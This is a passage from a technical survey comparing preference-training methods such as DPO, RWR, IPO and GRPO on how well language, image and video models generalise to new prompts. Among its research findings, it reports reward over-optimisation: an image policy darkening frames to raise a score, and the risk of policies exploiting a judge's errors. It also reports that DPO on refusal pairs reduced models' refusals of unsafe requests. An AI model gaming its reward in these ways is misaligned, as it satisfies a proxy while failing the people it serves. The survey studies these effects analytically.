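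Im and Li derive a guarantee for new prompts from this equation, but it needs strong assumptions. The embeddings must form $K$ pairs of narrow Gaussian clusters, one pair for each concept, such as risk aversion. One cluster in the pair holds statements that fit the concept, and the other holds statements that do not. The concepts must point in perpendicular directions, and all prompts in a cluster must have the same preferred and rejected token. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, the share of new prompts whose margin has the wrong sign is then, with high probability, at most

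$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

For a single concept, this simplified bound falls below 1 only when $Q$ exceeds about 5.6 billion, so it guarantees nothing for datasets of ordinary size. It also covers only new prompts from the same clusters. A positive margin means only that the implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly.

The theory is more useful for predicting how fast a model learns. More examples per concept should speed learning up, and more concepts should slow it down. Im and Li tested the prediction about concepts by training all the parameters of Meta's Llama-2 on statements from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. The margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training statements and new ones.

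The equation also suggests that a labelling budget is better spent on more prompts than on more pairs per prompt, although this is an inference from the simplified model and not a measured result. A second pair on the same prompt has the same embedding, so it influences other prompts along the same direction as the first pair. A new prompt about the same concept has a slightly different embedding. Over many such prompts, the shared part of the embeddings adds up, while the parts specific to each prompt tend to cancel.

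### One accepted sample out of four

RWR can go wrong by memorising. Suppose the reference model writes four replies about the jumper, and a judge accepts one, $y_1$, with a reward of 1 and gives the other three 0. With raw weights, the RWR loss on this prompt is

$$-\tfrac14\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$$

The loss is lowest when the policy always produces $y_1$ word for word. If a quarter of the reference model's replies are acceptable, the target that RWR is meant to approximate instead spreads its probability over all of those replies, in thousands of wordings. A single accepted sample doesn't show which part of the reply was useful, so training raises the probability of "blot" along with that of the greeting and any odd turn of phrase. Early updates may teach the policy something general about stains, but with repeated passes it can always lower the loss further by fitting the exact wording.

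The position of this minimum follows from simple arithmetic. Memorisation is only a conjectured explanation for the results of Furuta and colleagues, who trained on 128 videos for each of 120 prompts, far more than four. It gets some support from a control in which they trained the model to imitate its own videos with no reward. In theory this should change very little, because a model is already close to the best fit to its own output. Yet the share of videos that an AI judge accepted rose from 53.0% to 55.9% on training prompts and fell from 51.6% to 47.5% on test prompts. This pattern suggests that the model fitted the particular videos, although with only 40 test prompts some of the drop may be chance.

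The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means scoring the policy on held-out prompts during training and stopping when the score no longer rises. More than one pass can still help. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* varied the number of updates on each batch of samples in a synthetic task that rewarded short answers. For a method that imitates the best of several samples, two updates worked better than one, but reusing a batch many times could hurt. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one, which the paper attributes to PPO's correction for stale samples. These runs kept drawing fresh samples and did not compare known prompts with new ones, so they do not establish how many passes are safe for offline RWR.

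More accepted replies per prompt should also help, because the model then can't put all the probability on a single wording. This is a partial exception to the advice to prefer more prompts. One accepted reply per prompt gives RWR almost no information about which features of that reply matter.

### Pairs with a single judgement

DPO can fit a doubtful judgement as if it were certain. As the previous section explained, its loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show why $\beta$ cannot prevent this. If judges always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their preference only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never gives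 the losing response, however strong the KL penalty.

Small datasets can make preferences look unanimous by chance. Suppose 80% of judges would prefer a response that recommends blotting a stain to one that recommends the dry cleaner. Three judgements on that pair will all favour blotting 51% of the time. If 1,000 pairs with the same 80% split each receive one judgement, about 200 labels will favour the less popular response. A sufficiently flexible network can fit those 200 labels one prompt at a time, making the better response less likely on each. It then agrees with all its training labels, but the 200 have taught it only noise, which cannot help on a new prompt.

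A larger $\beta$ limits over-fitting only if training stops. The DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.007 when the gap in implicit reward reaches 5. To reach that gap, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities must change by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by a factor of 148 when $\beta$ is 1. With a larger $\beta$, the policy has moved much less by the time the loss reaches a given level, but the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues likewise mention early stopping to curb this over-fitting.

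They also explain why training through a separate reward model may overfit less. When labels are unanimous, the optimal rewards are infinite there too, but developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy near the reference model, a protection DPO lacks because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning, which can be infinite, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. For each pair, the loss is proportional to

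$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap, and overshooting it raises the loss. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and judges always prefer the first, DPO ends up giving the first response 100% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO ends up giving it 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, 62% when $\beta$ is 1, and 51% when $\beta$ is 10.

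Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations with three possible responses and one judgement for each pair. After 18,000 updates, DPO had converged on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when regularisation was strong. The simulations used three parameters and no prompts. Together with the proof, they show what the DPO loss converges to if training runs long enough, but not that a language model reaches that point or that IPO does better on new prompts.

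Tests on language models give IPO less support. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and related losses performed similarly on a summarisation task once each had a suitable $\beta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that after training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judged conversations, both DPO and IPO did significantly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The preference data did not cover these skills, and limiting the gap on pairs of conversational replies does not stop the policy from drifting on maths problems. The paper's proposed method adds a separate penalty for drift from the reference model, and it kept its performance on all three tests.

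*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to both losses. It covers cases where the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under fairly mild assumptions about the labelled responses, a policy that minimises DPO, IPO or any of a broad family of similar losses cannot improve where the reference model is poor without getting worse where it is ideal. The gap in these losses is zero for the reference model, and minimising the loss on almost any set of judgements moves the gap away from zero, even where the reference model needs no correction. The paper defines the ideal policy as one that reflects human preferences in proportion, so a policy that merely becomes more decisive counts as worse. The objective behind DPO has the same property, because multiplying by $\exp(r/\beta)$ changes even a perfect reference model. The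 theorem proves that some harm occurs but not that it is large.

### When the preferred response loses probability

If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3, the DPO loss falls. The lost probability could go to a terrible answer, as in the earlier example of a policy that recommends boiling water 90% of the time without a higher DPO loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training does reach such policies. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability.

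In their simplest experiment, the model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
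|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. But a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" should not start answering "Yes".

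The cause is how a network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and the network scores the token by multiplying this vector with the prompt's embedding. DPO moves the embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, each vector is a single number that measures negation, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −0.5, so training moves the embedding away from negation. A step of size 1 changes the scores by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". This lowers the loss because "No" falls less than "Never", but the only score that rises is that of "Yes".

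Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for training on a single pair. They treat the embeddings as free parameters and assume infinitely small training steps. For longer responses, the fall also depends on how similar the preferred and rejected responses are inside the network. They measure this with a score called CHES:

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the network's embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. To test it, they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the further the preferred responses fell, and with low scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

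In a safety test by Razin and colleagues, displacement made models refuse far fewer unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most such requests, and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar, so displacement, though well measured, does not explain a gap between known and new prompts. The loss improved while behaviour on the training prompts got worse, which is closer to over-optimisation than to over-fitting.

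One remedy is to add an imitation loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which rises whenever the preferred response loses probability. This prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates further. IPO does not solve the problem because its loss also depends only on a difference, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

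More prompts can make displacement worse, and they are safest to add when the two responses to each prompt differ clearly. In a toy problem in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses when there were few prompts but lowered the probability of both responses when there were many. With real preference data, DPO lowered both probabilities for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. For the larger Mistral-7B, trained on a dataset that pairs replies from models of different ability, DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The paper attributes the difference to the more distinct responses and the larger model, but the comparison changed both at once.

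### Does the downward push help on new prompts?

Furuta and colleagues suspect that DPO's direct downward push on the probability of bad videos helps on new prompts, though they call this a "guess". If they are right, bad videos keep too much probability on new prompts when training doesn't push it down.

The last-layer model used by Im and Li suggests that RWR can also lower the scores of replies it doesn't imitate on new prompts, even without a negative term. Suppose the policy recommends boiling 50% of the time, the dry cleaner 30% and blotting 20%, and RWR imitates one blotting reply. The scores of the three replies on a similar prompt then change in proportion to −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. But the indirect push against boiling fades quickly. Once the policy recommends blotting 99% of the time and the other two replies 0.5% each, this push has about 1% of its initial strength. At that point,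 DPO on the pair of blotting and boiling, with $\beta$ at 0.1, still has 70% of its initial push. DPO can therefore go on changing replies to new prompts long after RWR has almost stopped.

RWR is less suited to longer responses. A good and a bad reply about a stain share most of their words, so imitating the good one can make both more likely. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found that, on held-out data, imitating only the preferred responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, and the gap between them hardly grew. DPO widened the gap. In a toy problem, adding a term that lowers the probability of rejected responses to a method that imitates the best of several samples brought that method close to IPO. This experiment isolates the effect of lowering that probability better than any comparison of RWR with DPO.

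Offline DPO clearly beat imitation when the reference model rarely produced good responses, but all methods did about equally well on language models when the best responses were already common. A lemma in the paper guarantees that a negative term helps the preferred response if the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses do not, on average, point the same way. Similar responses, which are the ones that cause displacement, tend to violate that condition, so the guarantee often does not apply to them. These experiments show that the downward push makes offline learning more effective, but they did not compare training prompts with new ones, so they do not show that it closes the generalisation gap.

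Later experiments removed either the correct or the wrong answers during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained only on wrong answers generalised best, while models trained on both kinds fitted the training data best. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found wrong answers crucial for generalisation, and training on correct answers alone quickly made the model's output less varied. But the paper concludes that both kinds are necessary, because training on either alone damaged reasoning. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training only on wrong answers worked where the model was already strong, but training only on correct answers did better where it was weak. A weak model that learns only what to avoid may have no good alternative.

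*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, one more negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. Plausible but wrong answers were the most useful negatives. This may be compatible with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement, although the two seem to conflict. Training on a plausible wrong answer can teach a model to rank the right answer above it even while both become less probable.

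The experiments on reasoning problems sampled new responses during training, so they are weak evidence about offline methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined offline DPO directly. They took the final model's responses to held-out prompts and calculated, at earlier versions of the model, whether the upward and downward parts of the DPO update moved it towards those responses. The training data were UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-judged responses, and the main model was Pythia-2.8B.

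On held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, the upward part had most of the effect on the responses, and the downward part had no clear role. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the upward part had the larger effect at first and the downward part opposed it, but later in training this reversed. A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar switch. The guess by Furuta and colleagues therefore has some support for prompts from a different source but little for prompts like those in training, which are the kind they tested.

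Even the result on HH-RLHF is indirect, because the final responses are the model's own outputs, which may be good or bad. Wang and colleagues say that the contrast alone does not show whether performance is better or worse. A direct test would be to train offline RWR with and without a negative term on the same samples, and have independent judges score both policies on new prompts.

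## How did the methods compare on new prompts for images and video?

The closest comparison is a video study by Furuta and colleagues. They trained two copies of one model on the same generated videos, one with RWR and the other with DPO, and scored both on new prompts. They concluded that RWR over-fits and DPO generalises. Their results partly support this, but how much depends on the judge and the reward.

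### Forty new prompts and two kinds of judge

The video model has 3 billion parameters in two parts. The first part generates 16 frames of 24 by 40 pixels, and the second enlarges them. Fine-tuning changed only the first part. Before fine-tuning, the model was trained on 160,000 captioned clips of people handling everyday objects. It generates each video from a caption and an opening frame. The 120 training captions and 40 test captions describe actions such as "putting lighter into shoe". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected each of the 15,360 generated training videos based on eight of the video's frames.

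Each training run took 10,000 updates with a batch size of 64, so RWR went through its data about 42 times. Furuta and colleagues saved the model every 500 updates and reported the best of the last five versions, all from update 8,000 or later. If RWR began to memorise videos early in training, they could not have selected a version from before that happened.

For the evaluation, the researchers generated 32 videos per prompt and averaged the scores of the top eight, so the results reflect the model's better output. The table gives the percentage of videos that each kind of judge accepted. "Plain imitation" is the control run without a reward.

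| | AI judge: training prompts | AI judge: new prompts | Humans: training prompts | Humans: new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Plain imitation | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 50.9 | 33.6 | 23.4 |
| DPO | 56.6 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 28.1 |

The AI judge's figures are weak evidence that RWR over-fitted. Eight videos for each of 40 prompts is only 320 videos, so RWR's fall from 51.6% to 50.9% is a difference of two videos. DPO gained 11 videos on the same prompts. If every video were an independent draw, DPO's four-point lead over RWR would have a standard error of about four points, so this result alone could easily be chance.

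People accepted far fewer videos than the AI judge did, but even on new prompts they accepted more from RWR than from the untuned model. By their ratings, RWR over-fitted only in the sense that much of its improvement did not carry over to new prompts. It gained 13.9 points on training prompts and 5.3 on new ones, so about 38% of the improvement carried over. DPO gained 16.3 and 10.0 points, so about 62% carried over.

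Gemini judged the outputs and also supplied the training labels, so a policy that had learned to exploit errors in its judgements would still score well. Across 12 combinations of method and reward, Gemini's acceptance rates correlated fairly well with those of the human raters, at 0.75, but across the 160 individual prompts the correlation was only 0.23. Gemini is thus a reasonable guide to which training run went best but a weak one to which prompts a model handles well, and I would not rely on it to compare two videos.

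The test set also has a small flaw. Two of its 40 captions, "tearing paper into two pieces" and "pushing calculator from left to right", appear word for word in the training list, so these prompts are hardly new, though their opening frames may differ.

### Other rewards make the case against RWR stronger

Furuta and colleagues repeated the experiment with four automatic scores in place of the AI judge's labels. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a caption. HPSv2 and PickScore predict which of two pictures people would prefer, and optical flow measures how much movement a video contains. The human acceptance rates, in per cent, are more telling than the comparison on AI labels alone:

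| Reward used in training | RWR: training prompts | RWR: new prompts | DPO: training prompts | DPO: new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 19.8 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| CLIP | 27.2 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| HPSv2 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| PickScore | 25.7 | 11.6 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| Optical flow | 28.8 | 10.0 | 26.9 | 24.1 |
| AI judge's labels | 33.6 | 23.4 | 36.0 | 28.1 |

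With three of the five rewards, RWR improved the videos for training prompts but made those for new prompts clearly worse. With optical flow as the reward, the number of accepted videos for new prompts fell from 58 to 32, a drop of about three standard errors by the same rough calculation. DPO raised acceptance on new prompts with all five rewards and beat RWR each time. The ten runs share the same 40 test prompts, so they are not independent experiments, but the pattern is much stronger evidence than a two-video drop.

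RWR's results with CLIP and PickScore look much like those of plain imitation, which may be because these scores probably vary little between videos for the same caption. RWR with raw weights would then give good and bad videos nearly equal weight, which is close to imitating everything. An accept-or-reject label separates them sharply. If this explanation is right, repeated imitation of the model's own output causes the harm on new prompts, and a sharp reward offsets it. The optical-flow result fits this explanation less well, because that score can vary a good deal.

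RWR on CLIP raised the CLIP score slightly on new prompts, from 1.9275 to 1.9289, while human acceptance fell by almost a third. Measuring only the score used for training would have missed this drop. On training prompts, both measures rose. Only the gain in score carried over to new prompts, so the result matches neither of the earlier invented examples, which showed pure over-fitting and pure over-optimisation.

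The methods ranked in the same order on a much larger set of prompts. Furuta and colleagues generated videos for captions from about 8,500 other clips in the same collection and compared them with real footage using the Fréchet video distance, where lower is better. The distance was 10.8 before fine-tuning, 12.0 after DPO, 13.6 after RWR and 14.1 after plain imitation. All three methods increased the distance from real footage, and DPO increased it least. The measure doesn't assess whether a video shows what its caption describes, but the result makes it less likely that DPO did better on the 40 captions by chance.

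One weakness of DPO was the over-optimisation of HPSv2 mentioned earlier, in which the policy mainly learned to darken the frames without improving the movement. Furuta and colleagues saw similar over-optimisation with PickScore. The versions in their main comparison were not badly affected, and DPO on HPSv2 reached 25.0% acceptance on new prompts, as shown in the table. Whether the problem appears can therefore depend on how long training runs and which version the developers keep.

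### The second round

Furuta and colleagues then generated new videos with each tuned model, had Gemini label them, and trained again. With RWR, the share of videos the AI judge accepted rose from 56.4% to 58.8%, after starting at 52.7%. With DPO, it rose from 56.2% to 56.3%, or one more accepted video out of 1,280. The researchers think DPO stalled because most videos were good after one round, which made the labels for better and worse unreliable.

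The second-round figures combine training and test prompts, and three quarters of them were training prompts. RWR's gain of 31 videos could have come entirely from the training prompts, where it would amount to about three percentage points. A second round clearly helped RWR in this study, but the figures don't show that it fixed the over-fitting.

Furuta and colleagues recommend DPO when only an offline dataset is available, or when the reward is an automatic metric. They recommend RWR when there is a budget for further rounds, or when only a specific set of prompts matters. They advise against RWR without online samples if the model has to generalise.

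The human ratings support that last warning well, but the rest of the advice has weaker support. RWR led on known prompts by only 16 videos out of 960 with the AI judge, and human raters reversed that order when both methods trained on AI labels. The darkened frames are a reason to doubt the recommendation of DPO for automatic metrics, although DPO did generalise better than RWR with all four metrics. Anyone following that recommendation would need a separate judge to decide when to stop training.

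Furuta and colleagues left fully online training for later work because querying a large AI judge at every step was too expensive, video had no standard way to train a reward model, and policy gradients are sensitive to their settings. Sampling from image models takes less compute, so most of the online comparisons use them.

### Early online comparisons on images

In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared an online policy gradient with offline reward-weighted training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. They trained a separate model for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". Both methods learned from 20,000 images per prompt, scored by ImageReward, a reward model trained on human judgements. Both also had a penalty for drifting from the original model.

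The online version reached higher ImageReward scores on its training prompt. Eight human raters compared sets of four images, totalling 160 images from each method. On average, they preferred the online version for both fidelity to the prompt and image quality. Reward-weighted training often produced over-saturated colours.

Fan and colleagues show sample images for new prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, such as a green cat or a lion on the moon. Both methods improved on the original model in several of these cases, but there are too few images to rank the methods, and training on one prompt gives a model very little from which to generalise. The researchers also ran the online method on 104 captions together, where the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and on another 183, where it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. They tested on the same captions they used for training,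 and did not run the reward-weighted method for comparison. The study established that online training could work on image models, but it provides little evidence about generalisation.

Black and colleagues came closer to a fair test of the methods because their RWR baselines also sampled new images in every round. They rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for images that compress into small files, images that compress badly, or images that score highly on a model that predicts aesthetic ratings. They used 398 kinds of animal as prompts for the two file-size rewards and 45 common animals for the aesthetic reward. For the same number of scored images, their policy gradient earned clearly more reward than RWR on all three tasks, whether RWR used exponential or binary weights.

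Both methods refreshed their samples, so stale samples can't explain that gap. Black and colleagues attribute it to RWR's approximate loss on diffusion models, which their policy gradient avoids. So when an online policy gradient beats offline RWR on a diffusion model, we shouldn't attribute all of the gain to fresh samples. RWR doesn't have this problem on language models.

Black and colleagues compared the policy gradient with RWR on reward during training, but tested only the policy gradient on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the model on prompts that paired one of 45 animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. The improvement carried over to a capybara washing dishes and to "a duck taking an exam", which combines an animal from the training prompts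 with a new activity.

The training prompt "a dolphin riding a bike" provides unusually direct evidence of transfer. The original model never succeeded at it, so training on this prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce. The model improved on it because it was also learning to put other animals on bikes. Transfer can also spread unwanted changes. Nearly all the images became more like cartoons, although nobody had rewarded that style. Black and colleagues suspect that animals doing human activities appear mostly as illustrations in the original training data, or that cartoons are easier for the vision-language model to recognise.

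### DPO against GRPO at equal cost

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro. This model generates images token by token, as a language model generates text, so both losses use exact probabilities. The training prompts were 5,600 long, detailed descriptions from the T2I-CompBench benchmark. For each prompt, DPO trained on the best and worst of four images from the original model, while GRPO trained on groups of four images from the current model. With HPS, a human-preference score related to HPSv2, each method took about three hours on eight GPUs.

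They tested the results on T2I-CompBench itself and on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that begin with "a photo of". GenEval provides the new prompts, although it tests many of the same skills, such as getting colours, numbers and positions right. Higher scores are better on both.

| Reward used in training | T2I-CompBench: DPO | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | GenEval: DPO | GenEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
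| None (before fine-tuning) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

With every reward, DPO scored three to eight points higher than GRPO on the in-domain benchmark, while GRPO scored higher on GenEval by at most two points. DPO trained with HPS or ImageReward scored slightly below the untuned model on GenEval, whereas GRPO scored above it with every reward.

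The small average loss on GenEval combines large changes in particular skills. With HPS, DPO raised the score for giving each object its own colour from 63.5 to 70.3, but its counting score fell from 54.4 to 48.1 and its position score fell from 76.3 to 67.3. GRPO improved both counting and position, to 60.6 and 78.8. DPO with HPS was also strong on colour and weaker than GRPO on spatial relations on T2I-CompBench. Its losses on GenEval may therefore come partly from which skills the model learned from the HPS pairs, and less from the unfamiliar wording of the prompts.

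UnifiedReward, which scores images with a multimodal language model, gave the best GenEval results for both methods. Tong and colleagues had expected this from a simpler test, in which they used each reward model to pick the best of four images from the original model. Selection alone scored 82.1 on GenEval with HPS, 82.4 with ImageReward and 84.5 with UnifiedReward, the same order as after training. Three reward models are too few to establish a rule. All three selection scores are higher than that of any fine-tuned model in the table, so for someone who can generate four images per request, choosing among them may be better than either method of training.

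DPO also learned considerably more than GRPO on the training task in the same computing time, and a policy that changes less has less chance to lose skills elsewhere. Training GRPO further partly supports this explanation. The next table shows the results with HPS when Tong and colleagues ran further rounds, added prompts written by GPT-4o, or generated more images per prompt. In the further rounds, they resampled DPO's pairs from the updated policy and replaced the reference model for both methods.

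| Training | T2I-CompBench: DPO | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | GenEval: DPO | GenEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| One further round | 55.1 | 50.7 | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Two further rounds | 55.2 | 51.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| Three further rounds | 55.3 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Twice as many prompts | 54.1 | 50.7 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| Three times as many prompts | 54.3 | 51.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
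| 8 images per prompt | 55.2 | 51.1 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.9 | 52.0 | 75.3 | 78.5 |

(The GenEval score for DPO with eight images follows from the percentage gain that Tong and colleagues report. Their table has 55.17 there, apparently copied from the other benchmark.)

Over repeated DPO rounds, the in-domain score kept rising slowly, but the GenEval score peaked after two further rounds, just above that of the untuned model. Tong and colleagues call the later decline significant and suggest that the policy over-fits its preference data. The decline was 0.7 points, which I would treat as a warning at most. GRPO lost a point on GenEval over its further rounds even though it used fresh images throughout, so sampling from the current policy is not enough to protect performance on another domain.

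Tripling the number of prompts raised DPO's GenEval score from 77.3 to 79.3, higher than it reached with any number of further rounds and higher than GRPO's score with the same prompts. This is consistent with the earlier inference from Im and Li's simplified model that adding new prompts is better than adding more pairs on old ones. Using eight images per prompt helped DPO about as much, but with sixteen its score fell well below its starting point. The best and worst of sixteen images are more extreme, and Tong and colleagues think that DPO learns the reward model's biases from such pairs.

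GRPO's advantage over DPO on GenEval (79.2 against 77.3) depends on the number of prompts and images used. With three times as many prompts, DPO matched standard GRPO on GenEval and did better in domain.

### Flow-matching models

Many current image generators use flow matching, in which a network learns which direction to move a noisy picture to make it clean. Sampling is usually deterministic after the initial noise, so it doesn't provide the step-by-step probabilities that GRPO needs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at every step while preserving the overall distribution of pictures. It also reduces the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which makes training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. This removes much of the computation that made online training unattractive for Furuta and colleagues.

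Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts in the style of GenEval, so this benchmark tests the model on a familiar kind of prompt. They removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions that only swap the order of two objects. They used an object detector to compute the reward. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three earns 0.75. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Tong and colleagues gained only one or two points by training on other prompts, but the base models also differed.

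Two further tests used less familiar prompts. Training on 60 classes of object raised a model's score from 0.64 to 0.90 on prompts about 20 other classes. Training to draw two, three or four objects raised the score from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts asking for five or six. The model had evidently learned something about counting that extends beyond the numbers in training, but it still failed on about half of these prompts.

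Online training improved the model's scores in six of the seven categories of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark that Tong and colleagues used for training. It helped most where the benchmark tested skills the model had already practised with differently worded prompts. The score for two-dimensional positions nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, and the colour score rose from 0.799 to 0.838. The score for texture, which the GenEval training did not cover, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724.

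These results all used a KL penalty, which mattered most outside the training task. Testing only on the rewarded task would have missed two problems that appeared without it. The model also reached 0.95 on GenEval without the penalty, but an automatic rating of image quality on DrawBench, a separate and varied set of prompts, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 with the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality ratings held up, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

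In a direct comparison by Liu and colleagues, *Flow-GRPO* beat plain imitation and offline RWR and DPO by a large margin, and it also beat the online variants of all three. For RWR and DPO, they drew on the flow-matching versions in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025). Online DPO did better than offline DPO, which is evidence that fresh samples help when the method stays the same. RWR did not improve as training went on, unlike in the second round of the video study. The tests on unseen objects and larger numbers compare only the GRPO-trained model with the untuned one, so they don't show whether offline DPO would have transferred less.

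Newer studies mostly compare online methods with one another. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO, reaches 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while the original reaches 0.95 in 5,600. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the methods on GenEval. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) compares its online method with four others, including *Flow-GRPO* and DiffusionNFT, but not with offline DPO or RWR.

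## How did the methods compare when language models met new domains?

Most of the new prompts in the image and video studies resembled the training prompts. Language models have been tested on larger changes, such as from Reddit posts in training to news in testing. An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, but did not include DPO. It tested two base models on summarisation and on following instructions. PPO generalised better to new inputs, especially when these differed a lot from the training data, but it made the responses much less varied.

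Karouzos and colleagues tested five preference methods in a similar way: DPO, PPO, GRPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO and ORPO are both offline. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, while ORPO combines imitation of the preferred response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and both had only been pre-trained.

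In the standard set-up, each model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training, both on data from the source domain only. For summarisation, the preference data were 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each model's summaries against ones written by people. The test posts were not in the training data, so even the Reddit score measures performance on new prompts, though these come from the source domain.

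### What a small gap means

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won after training on Reddit data alone.

| Method | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 |
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
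| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 |

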